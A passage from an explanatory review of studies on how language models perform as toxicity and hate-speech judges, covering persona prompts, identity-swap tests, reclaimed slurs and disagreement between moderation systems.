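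The racial gap remained with these factors included. The odds of agreement were about 11% lower for Black annotators than for White annotators, which would reduce a 60% chance of agreeing with the model to 57%. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, both models were also about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' offensiveness ratings than from White annotators'. Their data overlap with those of the other two studies, so the three results aren't fully independent. Still, a small default gap between White and Black annotators is much better supported than any default by gender or education.

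### Profiles made some matches worse

In Occhipinti and colleagues' experiment, telling a judge to answer as a Black annotator worsened its match with Black annotators, which was already weaker by default. For instruction-tuned models, the "Black" profile lowered the offensiveness score by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the judge's probability one step further from Black annotators' real ratings. The "Asian" and "woman" profiles each lowered it by 0.035. The largest drop in the study was for Black women, at 0.087.

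The average over all groups doesn't show this, because the profiles for White people and for men helped. With all tasks combined, profiles improved the results of five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, worsened those of five and made no difference to two. The losses were mostly in judging offensiveness. No minority profile did worse on politeness, and only the "Black" profile clearly did worse on intimacy.

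The next table shows how much each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the average of all annotators, and how much the profile changed the models' ratings. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 1. Base models have no instruction tuning.

| Group | Actual difference among people | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
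| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the instruction-tuned models exaggerated the difference by about half. The models also gave higher ratings when told to judge as women, although female annotators rated the comments much as everyone else did. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, in which the profile brings out an expectation that the group takes offence easily.

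Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. For Black men, the profile raised ratings by 0.063, almost exactly the real difference of 0.061, but the match still got worse. The match also depends on how the judge rates comments without a profile. As an invented example, suppose people rate a comment at 0.30 on average, Black annotators rate it at 0.35, and the judge without a profile rates it at 0.40. If the judge correctly adds 0.05 for a Black annotator, its rating becomes 0.45, which is 0.10 too high instead of 0.05. Across models and profiles, a larger rise in the offensiveness rating went with a larger loss in s (r = −0.93), which suggests that many ratings were already too high.

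The politeness results support this explanation. The judges rated politeness at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.58 for people. Profiles tended to raise the judges' ratings, so the match usually improved. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average. Asian annotators found the emails less polite than average, while the "Asian" profile made the models rate the emails as more polite. A closer match with a group's ratings therefore doesn't prove that the judge has learned anything about that group.

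### Is instruction tuning to blame?

Eleven of the models came in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Profiles improved ten of the eleven base models and, on average, helped every group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the harm to minority groups.

The table suggests that the base models succeeded partly because they overrated offensiveness to begin with and most profiles lowered their ratings. They did get the gap between two groups about right, rating offensiveness 0.075 higher with the "Black" profile than with the "White" profile, compared with a real gap of 0.070. Instruction-tuned models produced a gap of 0.106. On politeness, both kinds of model got the direction of the gap wrong.

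Instruction tuning also covers several kinds of training, and the study can't separate their effects. Training a model to avoid causing offence may teach it to treat any mention of a minority group as a warning sign. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but the effect of profiles had almost no relationship to size, so choosing a larger model doesn't solve the problem.

These results cover only English texts and profiles with at most two attributes, and the researchers had too few non-binary or Hispanic annotators to include them. They used the probabilities of the answer letters without checking them against written answers, and they didn't test the largest commercial models. It is also unclear how many yes/no toxicity verdicts would change, since a shift of 0.08 matters only for comments near the cut-off. The results are still a strong reason not to use a profile in place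 of annotators from the group, as Occhipinti and colleagues also advise.

### Changing the format of the profile

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better-written profile could avoid the stereotypes. It compared three ways of assigning a persona: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and a short interview in which the persona states her identity. It also varied whether the prompt named the group or implied it through a surname such as Hernandez. Five models then wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies, and answered questions from American opinion surveys.

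Interview-style prompts and surnames both led to less stereotyped writing. For example, fewer self-descriptions of Black personas mentioned "strength" or "resilience". With the interview format, the best model's average distance from people's survey answers fell from 0.14 to 0.12. Lutz and colleagues recommend the format for this kind of work.

Occhipinti and colleagues also tried an interview format, which made their instruction-tuned judges worse. Compared with the ordinary profile, it lowered Δs by 0.020 on average and made the effect negative for all 16 groups, including those the ordinary profile had helped. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A model can avoid clichés when it describes a Black woman and still overestimate how offensive Black women find a comment. Neither study tested surnames on toxicity or offensiveness ratings.

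### Political and personality profiles

Political profiles hardly affect accuracy, which might make them seem harmless. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models answer a political questionnaire under 200,000 short persona descriptions, then kept the personas with the most extreme answers. With these personas, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 10,000 posts went from 80.8% to 81.3%.

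The personas changed which posts the models flagged. The largest Llama model flagged 36.7% of the posts under left-wing libertarian personas and 31.5% under right-wing authoritarian ones. The left-wing personas caught more of the hate speech and the right-wing ones raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was similar.

Civelli and colleagues also tested 688 posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows the share that two Llama 3.1 models flagged.

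| Target of the post | 8B, left persona | 8B, right persona | 70B, left persona | 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

In the smaller model, left-wing personas flagged more attacks regardless of the target, while in the larger one, personas on each side were more likely to flag attacks on their own side. Real partisans may do the same, but the study didn't compare the personas with real people, so it's unclear whether the larger model imitated partisans well or caricatured them. Either way, a platform that gave its moderation model a political persona would treat the two sides differently, and its accuracy figures might not show this.

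There is a comparison with people for personality. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked 293 students and university staff to judge 20 offensive or hateful posts and report their own Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 personality types assigned by a popular questionnaire. People with "feeling" types tended to call more posts hate speech than people with "thinking" types.

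The researchers then gave the same types, with descriptions, to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models often reversed the human pattern, becoming more confident that a post was hateful when given "thinking" or "judging" traits. They also exaggerated the differences between types. In one dataset, Qwen 2.5 gave different verdicts on 63% of the posts as an ENFP than as an ESFP, types that differ by only one letter. In the survey, people of both types labelled more than 60% of the posts as hate speech. The survey averaged about 18 people per type, too few to measure differences between personalities precisely, but its results don't suggest a gap as large as Qwen's.

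### Do the explanations change with the profile?

If a model really took on another reader's perspective, it might give different reasons as well as different labels. *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection* (Draetta, Lo and colleagues, 2025) asked five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether posts were offensive and why, under every combination of gender, race and political leaning in its data. The prompt included four worked examples, so the test wasn't strictly zero-shot.

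Very little changed. Llama 3.1, the most accurate of the five models, gave the same label with a full profile as with none in 97.5% of cases. Beck and colleagues saw much larger changes in Dolly. The effect may be smaller here because a yes/no label leaves less room for change than a five-level rating, and because the worked examples steadied the answers. Profiles raised Llama's macro-F1 from 0.779 to 0.788 at best, and lowered Ministral's from 0.579 to between 0.516 and 0.528.

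The researchers converted the explanations into numerical vectors and grouped similar ones together. The explanations grouped by label rather than by profile, so those for "offensive" read much the same whichever profile the model was given. With a racial and political profile in the prompt, Llama flagged a tweet that affectionately greeted "all my beautiful bitches", and its explanation was that the tweet used derogatory language towards women. The profile hadn't helped it recognise a friendly use of the word.

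When Llama's label did change, it usually went from "offensive" to "not offensive". With race and political leaning in the prompt, Llama switched between a right and a wrong answer in 120 of 3,072 cases, and 95 of those switches were in that direction. Of the 95, 57 corrected a false alarm and 38 introduced a miss.

In some of the misses, Llama's explanation changed along with the label. One post called America "trash" and blamed immigrants. Without a profile, Llama labelled it offensive because it conveyed "a xenophobic message". With a profile, Llama labelled it not offensive, describing it as "a political statement" expressing a negative opinion about the country and its immigration policies. Every annotator who rated the post, whatever their race or politics, had found it offensive.

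## Does the verdict stay the same when only the group in the comment changes?

To run an identity swap, a researcher might give a judge the sentence "I can't stand Muslims" and then "I can't stand immigrants". If the judge labels one hateful and the other harmless, the name of the group must have made the difference, unless the judge's label also changes when the same sentence is repeated.

Error rates for each group can't alone show whether the verdict depends on the group, because different groups usually appear in different comments. Suppose a judge wrongly flags every harmless sentence that contains a reclaimed slur, but no other harmless sentence. A test set has 100 harmless sentences about Black people, 15 of them with a reclaimed slur, and 100 about Muslims, none with one. The false positive rates are 15% and 0%, yet swapping the group in a sentence that fits both would not change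 the verdict. Error rates can also hide a real bias if the sentences about the disfavored group happen to be easier to judge.

Researchers make most swaps by filling templates with one group after another. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes an alternative, in which a language model rewrites existing Dutch sentences. One prompt called for replacing the group and preserving the meaning. Another allowed changes to other words too, as long as the sentence still made sense and was no more or less toxic. The second prompt produces more natural sentences, since a stereotype about one group is often nonsense about another. But it also changes more than the group, and it relies on the language model to keep the toxicity equal.

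### Over-flagging in 2024

An earlier study that didn't swap groups shows why swaps are needed. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Mixtral 8x7B on implicit hate speech. It used 1,200 posts from the Implicit Hate corpus, 1,200 from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 260 sentences from ToxiGen, and left out anything with profanity. Each prompt included six labelled examples, so the test wasn't strictly zero-shot.

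Half of the posts in each test were hateful, so the share of harmless posts each model flagged (its false positive rate) can be calculated from the published precision and recall. The table gives this rate for two of the five prompts. For the fill-in prompt, the model had to complete "It is a [MASK] statement" with "hateful" or "neutral". For the explanation prompt, it had to answer yes or no and then give reasons.

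| Model | Prompt | Implicit Hate | Social Bias Inference Corpus | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Fill-in | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Explanation | 26% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Fill-in | 63% | 41% | 18% |
| Llama 2 | Explanation | 33% | 26% | 6% |
| Mixtral | Fill-in | 99% | 76% | 22% |
| Mixtral | Explanation | 51% | 23% | 8% |

F1 for the hateful class barely reflected Mixtral's over-flagging. With the fill-in prompt, Mixtral flagged nearly everything but still scored 0.67 on Implicit Hate, compared with 0.72 for GPT-3.5.

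Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. Their example is the news headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports an attack without endorsing it. The models made far fewer mistakes on ToxiGen, where the harmless sentences included one about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century, so naming a group was not enough to trigger a false alarm. The researchers didn't replace "black women" with another group, so it isn't clear whether the group or the words "vandals" and "target" caused the false alarm.

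Some of the errors probably came from the answer format rather than sensitivity to minorities. When the prompt offered the options "A: Yes" and "B: No", Mixtral flagged every post from the Social Bias Inference Corpus but only 16% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen.

False alarms would be less of a problem if the judge were less confident about them, because the platform could send those comments to a human reviewer. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the percentage the model stated, how often its answers agreed when the prompt or examples varied, and the probability of the answer token. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5. AUC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

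| Measure of confidence | AUC, Implicit Hate | Calibration error, Implicit Hate | AUC, ToxiGen | Calibration error, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.580 | 0.054 | 0.788 | 0.144 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.575 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.035 |
| Token probability | 0.667 | 0.151 | 0.959 | 0.045 |

On Implicit Hate, the models' stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It was mostly between 70% and 80%, which happened to be near the models' accuracy on that dataset. On the easier ToxiGen sentences, they stated about the same confidence, which was too low. The six examples in the prompt gave confidence figures of 60%, 70% and 90%, so the models may have copied that range. Mixtral's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on all three datasets (AUC 0.50).

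### The same sentence about seven groups

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran a much better controlled test, reported in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They used the 421 HateCheck templates (325 hateful, 96 not) that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Using every template for every group gave 2,947 sentences. In the prompt, they named hate speech as the thing to classify but did not define it, and they asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason.

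Their measure is the excess error of a group g:

Δ(g) = average over templates t of [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other groups h]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the judge gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 otherwise. Wang and Song calculate it separately for hateful templates, where an error is a miss, and for harmless ones, where an error is a false alarm. In this invented example with three groups and four hateful templates, 1 means that the judge missed the sentence.

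| Template | Women | Muslims | Trans people | Women minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge misses 75% of the sentences about women, and their excess error is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, or 37.5 percentage points. Excess error is 0 for Muslims and −37.5 points for trans people. The third template adds nothing to any group's excess error because the judge misses every version of it. Excess error therefore measures unequal treatment, not accuracy, and a judge that missed all hate speech would have an excess error of 0 for every group.

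The next table gives the results for the hateful templates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, calculated over all 3,728 sentences in HateCheck. A template has mixed verdicts if the judge was right for some groups and wrong for others.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Templates with mixed verdicts | Excess misses for women (points) | The same, with a definition in the prompt |
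|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | – |

Hy4's 8.3 points amount to about 27 extra misses in 325 sentences. Hy4 also missed statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often than statements about the other groups. No other group had a clear excess of misses in any model. Anyone who used Hy4 or DeepSeek to compare how much hate different groups receive would underestimate the share aimed at women.

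Overall accuracy did not predict the size of the gap. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy of the four models and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Despite its higher overall accuracy, DeepSeek was worse than MiniMax at judging hate against women.

The size of Hy4's gap is less certain than its 95% interval of 5.4 to 11.2 points suggests. The interval treats each template as separate evidence, but Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its misspelt version together, and nine of the 32 hateful statements about women that it missed were spelling variants. Still, the misses covered 13 of HateCheck's categories and included plain statements such as "Women are just so sickening."

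*HateCheck* (2020), the paper that introduced the templates, already reported this weakness in one BERT classifier, which misjudged sentences about women twice as often as those about other groups. Wang and Song take it as a sign of a structural problem that the gap recurs in very different models. But Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group in the original test, and MiniMax shows hardly any gap now, so the gap doesn't seem inevitable in language models.

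Wang and Song also examined another common score for altered sentences, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge gets both versions right. It added almost nothing to the separate accuracies for the original and altered versions. In a set of film reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion, DeepSeek got 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions right. If the errors were independent, it would get both right in 87.9% of pairs, and the actual figure was 87.7%. The difference was similarly small on HateCheck. A pair score also doesn't show which group is worse off.

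### "Personal dislike"

In their explanations, the models tended to treat hostility toward women as personal and the same hostility toward trans people as hateful. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful because the comment expressed personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hateful because it showed aversion to the group. GLM called "I really am just going to murder that woman" exaggerated frustration with an individual, but called the version about a trans person an explicit threat and hate speech.

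Wang and Song counted such cases among the templates that a model had missed for women but got right for other groups. A template counted if the model's reason for the missed sentence denied that it targeted a group, or described it as personal, while the reason for at least one other version mentioned a protected group. This was true of 22 of 30 templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. MiniMax missed only two statements about women, and neither counted. When the other three models judged another group's version correctly, they described it as personal at most 7% of the time.

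Some contrast is unavoidable because a model that has just answered "non-hateful" has to give a reason for that label. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, so the reason may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Wang and Song therefore treat the reasons as stated criteria, not as evidence of the model's internal process. The counts do show which justification the models gave. For immigrants, Hy4 often gave a different one, describing hostility as political opinion.

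The counting method may also have contributed to the result. A program looked for fixed patterns in the reasons, and the published description of the "personal" pattern includes phrases such as "toward a woman" but no equivalent for a Muslim or an immigrant. The program might therefore have found personal readings more easily in reasons about women.

A more basic objection to the comparison is that the two threats aren't quite equivalent. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so there is some reason to read the first threat as personal. But this can't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which mentions no individual.

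The models also labelled other personal abuse as hate speech, which counts against the objection. All four models were wrong about the same 26 HateCheck sentences, compared with the 2.7 that Wang and Song would expect if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 attacked an individual or a target without protected status but were labelled hate speech, including "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed." GLM therefore labelled "She should be killed" as hate speech but classified a threat to murder "that woman" as personal rather than hateful. If the models exempted personal hostility, they should have exempted both.

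### Would a definition or a confidence cut-off help?

The models may have been applying a definition of hate speech that leaves out hostility to women. Wang and Song tested this by adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt. It covers abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, and its protected characteristics include sex and gender identity.

The gap for women narrowed from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes were small enough to be chance. For DeepSeek, the data are consistent with anything from nearly closing the gap to slightly widening it. "No clear improvement" is a fairer summary than Wang and Song's statement that the definition left the gap unchanged. The personal reading still appeared in 8 of DeepSeek's 9 remaining misses and 20 of Hy4's 27. Even when given the definition, DeepSeek decided that the threat to murder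 "that woman" didn't target her as a member of a protected group.

The definition had a clearer, harmful effect on verdicts about immigrants. Its list of protected groups includes national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 statements it had previously caught, with the explanation that immigrants weren't on the list. HateCheck counts these as errors, although Hy4 was arguably following its instructions. A platform that lists protected groups in its prompt should therefore check for omissions.

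Wang and Song conclude that models follow what a definition leaves out more strictly than what it includes. Their evidence about omissions comes from one model and one group, and they tested only one definition.

Sending low-confidence verdicts to human moderators wouldn't close the gap either, because the models were about as confident in their mistakes about women as in those about other groups. Raising the cut-off would send moderators more mistakes about every group, not just women. Overall, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well for GLM (AUC 0.925) and DeepSeek (0.904), and less well for MiniMax (0.778), which was at least 90% confident in 84% of its mistakes. These figures are far better than GPT-3.5's in 2024, but HateCheck is a much easier test than the Implicit Hate corpus.

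Wang and Song got these results by testing four models from Chinese developers on short, artificial English sentences. They didn't test Claude, GPT or Gemini. They cite an earlier study that found the same weakness in GPT-3.5, but it is unknown whether the strongest current models share it.

### False alarms and reclaimed slurs

Most of GLM's apparent bias on harmless sentences disappeared when only the group changed. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the 96 harmless templates that all seven groups share, the excess false-alarm rate for Black people was 3.6 points, or three to four sentences. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so a small bias may remain.

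A Black user whose post is removed is harmed just as much whether the judge reacted to a slur or to the mention of Black people, but the swap does change the remedy. Training a judge to treat group names equally wouldn't prevent these false alarms, because the judge needs to recognise when a slur is used in a friendly way.

An identity-swap test can also miss a serious problem that affects every group. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so the model would pass a test of equal treatment while silencing people who object to abuse.

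Judges have long struggled with reclaimed slurs. In the original *HateCheck* tests, Perspective wrongly flagged all 19 sentences with a reclaimed form of the n-word and all 32 with two forms of a slur for gay men. One BERT classifier got 89.5% of the n-word sentences right but none of the others, so success with one slur didn't carry over to another. GLM made eight errors, so it probably now gets 11 of the 19 n-word sentences right. This is progress, but the error rate is still high.

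Real posts are harder to judge. In the audit by Chance and Chang, eight systems' agreement with the majority of community annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model exceeded that accuracy, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompts.

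The worst system was WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, which flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because WildGuard is designed to check requests to a chatbot, and these were ordinary posts. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, put both reclaimed and derogatory posts mostly in the same category, hate.

All the systems tended to do worst on the n-word and best on the slur for women. Chance and Chang suggest that the models recognise the language of Black communities least well. That may be right, but the posts for each slur were different, so the posts themselves could explain the gap, a problem that identity swaps avoid. The human labels were also least reliable for the n-word. Chance and colleagues, who collected them, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur for gay men and 0.21 for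 the slur for women. Such low agreement among annotators limits how closely even an excellent judge can match their majority vote.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the explanations more consistently than it improved the verdicts. Without the definitions, the models described the reclaimed slur for women as playful or affectionate and connected the reclaimed slur for gay men with LGBTQ identity. With them, the explanations for all three slurs used words from the prompt, such as "pride" and "camaraderie". Chance and Chang found that these words also appeared in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. A moderator reading such explanations might think the model had applied the definition carefully, even when the verdict was wrong.

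### Black and White people in real comments

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger but cruder comparison. It uses stored answers from 56 language models that were asked whether each of 2,000 CivilComments comments was toxic. Half of the comments mention Black people and half mention White people. A model's gap is the difference in the percentage flagged as toxic between the two halves.

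| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 29.5% | 0.2 |
| RedPajama base 3B | 53.8% | 76.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.5% | 10.7 |
| text-ada-001 | 70.6% | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0% | 23.1 |
| RedPajama instruct 3B | 72.2% | 9.1 |

The gap exceeded 10 points in 23 of the 56 models. Kher and colleagues don't report its direction, so the figures don't show how many models flagged comments about Black people more often.

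A model could have a small gap and still judge badly. Only 29.4% of the comments were toxic, so a model that never flagged anything would be 70.6% accurate and have no gap. Four models had exactly those scores. OPT 66B also had a small gap, but its accuracy of 29.5% means it must have called almost everything toxic. Only six models were more accurate than one that never flags a comment.

A large gap isn't proof of bias either, because the comments about each group differ in more than the group they mention. Kher and colleagues treat equal flagging rates as the fair outcome, which is right only if the sets of comments are equally toxic. They needed a varied set of models to test their selection method, and most of these date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current judges.

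### Correcting the differences with a second prompt

A platform could swap the group in each comment to check for unequal treatment, then correct the verdict before acting on it. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, called FairToT. It replaces the group in a sentence with a placeholder, fills in several groups, and asks the model how likely each version is to be implicit hate. The variance of these scores shows how much the verdict depends on the group.

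In one of their examples, a remark about average IQ scored 0.92 for Black people, 0.95 for Jews, 0.93 for Muslims and 0.01 for White people, which is a variance of 0.16. FairToT combines the sentence's variance, V, with a measure of how unstable the model's scores for each group are in general, E:

R = 0.5 × V / 0.25 + 0.5 × E

FairToT intervenes if R is at least 0.35. In the example, E is 0.86, so R = 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.75 and it intervenes. But E alone contributes 0.43, which is already above the threshold, so FairToT would intervene even if the sentence had identical scores for every group. The paper's main text defines E in a different way that would usually make it much smaller, so it isn't clear how selective FairToT is in practice.

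The correction is a second prompt that shows the model all the versions together, with instructions to check that only the group differs, judge the harm while ignoring the group, and then assign new probabilities. With GPT-3.5 on the Implicit Hate corpus, the average variance fell from 0.11–0.12 to about 0.0001 or less. The fall was similarly large with Llama 3.1 8B.

These results show little more than that the models can follow an instruction to write nearly equal numbers. The prompt required the probabilities to lie within 0.02 of each other. It also specified how to produce them, by starting from one value and adding −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in a repeating pattern. For four groups, the offsets are −0.01, 0, +0.01 and −0.01, which have a variance of 0.000069. Ren and colleagues report exactly this variance for all five sentences in their worked example, and most of their averages are close to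 it.

Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and their test contained only implicit hate. A system that gave every sentence a score of 0.5 would have looked even fairer. In their illustration, the scores for versions of a sentence about Black people, White people and immigrants go from 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 to 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. If the sentence is hateful, the scores for Black people and immigrants moved in the wrong direction. Applied to Hy4, the same approach could close the gap for women by catching more hate against them or by missing more hate against everyone else, and FairToT's measures wouldn't distinguish the two.

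Equal scores may not be the right goal for real posts. One tweet in the worked example reads "come together white people or perish". The model scored it at 0.05, but scored the versions about Black people, Jews and Muslims between 0.87 and 0.95. The dataset draws on the accounts of American extremist groups, so the original is probably a white nationalist appeal and 0.05 looks too low. "Come together Muslims or perish" could be a threat from an outsider or an appeal by a Muslim to other Muslims. Changing the group also changes the likely speaker, so a different score might be reasonable.

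## Do models agree with each other, and can their confidence be trusted?

A toxicity judge can be consistent in three ways. It can agree with other models, repeat its verdict when asked again, and report confidence that matches how often it is right. A judge can do all three and still perform poorly. A model that labels every comment harmless always repeats its verdicts and always agrees with another model that does the same. A model that reports 60% confidence in every verdict and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong about 40% of comments.

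In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models classify 521 messages from a white supremacist forum as hateful or not, three times each. Command-R, a 104-billion-parameter model, had nearly the same macro-F1 in every run (a standard deviation of 0.002), but its average was only 0.38. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled more than 90% of the non-hateful messages as hateful every time.

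### Seven systems, the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the largest comparison between systems. Fasching and Lelkes built over 1.3 million sentences from templates and gave them to seven systems: four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. About 960,000 of the sentences were hostile. Each hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and added a phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most then continued with a call for exclusion or violence. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences, so differences between groups can't come from the rest of the text.

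Fasching and Lelkes prompted the language models for a rating from 1 to 10 and a "T" if the text needed flagging or an "F" if it was safe, without defining hate speech. The other three systems accept only the text and return a score from 0 to 1, so the researchers converted all the scores to that scale.

The average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The table shows the averages for two of the groups.

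| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.417 | 0.814 |

For "woke people", the highest and lowest average scores differ by 0.526, although the sentences are identical. By category of group, scores varied least for sexual orientation (a standard deviation of 0.19), gender (0.22) and race (0.23), and most for education and interest groups (0.31 each).

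Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the systems detect hate speech against traditionally protected groups more readily. That is plausible, but the categories also differ in their wording. Five of the eight entries for sexual orientation seem to be slurs, while the entries for education include "graduate students" and "high school dropouts". A slur pushes most systems' scores towards the top of the scale, which leaves little room for the scores to differ.

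The missing definition also matters because many definitions of hate speech cover religion but not political attitudes or education. A system that gives a low score to an attack on "woke people" may be applying one of these definitions correctly. The study can't show whether the systems disagreed about what the sentences expressed or about which groups the term "hate speech" covers.

### Scores that don't share a scale

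A score of 0.6 means different things in different systems. For the two moderation services, it is the system's confidence that the text breaks a rule. For Perspective, it is the probability that a comment is toxic, and for the language models, it is a rating of how hateful the text is. If a sentence is clearly but only moderately hateful, a language model could rate it 5 out of 10 and a moderation service could return 0.99.

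Fasching and Lelkes also estimated the score at which each system starts to flag a sentence, except for Perspective, which gives no yes/no verdict. They fitted a curve to each system's scores and verdicts and used its turning point as the threshold, which was about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.629 for Mistral's. OpenAI's service would therefore flag a sentence it scored at 0.5, while Mistral's would not flag one it scored at 0.6. A system with a higher average score is not necessarily stricter, and the gap of 0.526 doesn't measure how often the systems' verdicts differ.

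The language models' thresholds varied by group. Mistral Large began flagging at about 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people, but it often refused to score sentences with slurs, so the last figure covers only the sentences it scored. Claude and GPT-4o had thresholds close to zero for the most severe anti-Black slur, meaning they flagged nearly every sentence containing it. With so few unflagged sentences, the exact threshold has little meaning.

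OpenAI's service and Perspective differ in how they respond to particular groups, not only in their scales. OpenAI's service scored 0.09 below Perspective for "woke people" and 0.23 above it for Christians. If one system simply gave higher scores than the other, the gap would have the same sign for every group.

Comparing each score with the system's own threshold is also safe. Positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members averaged above 0.99 on Mistral's service, far above its threshold, and 0.03 on OpenAI's, far below its threshold. Mistral's service would probably remove a post saying "All KKK members are great people", and OpenAI's would probably leave it up. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems' average scores were below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged around 0.1.

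The systems also disagreed about sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". For racial slurs, especially those against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's service averaged from 0.018 to 0.142, again below its threshold. Across all seven systems, such sentences averaged 0.616 with the most severe anti-Black slur and less than 0.035 with "commies". Fasching and Lelkes treat the friendly sentences with slurs as implicit hate speech. That is reasonable when the writer is an outsider, but someone who has reclaimed the slur might write the same words sincerely.

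The study has no human ratings, so it shows that the systems disagree but not which of them is right. Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the verdicts with people's perceptions, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. The study's language models date from 2024, and its artificial sentences leave out the context and coded language of real posts.

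### When models agree, are they right?

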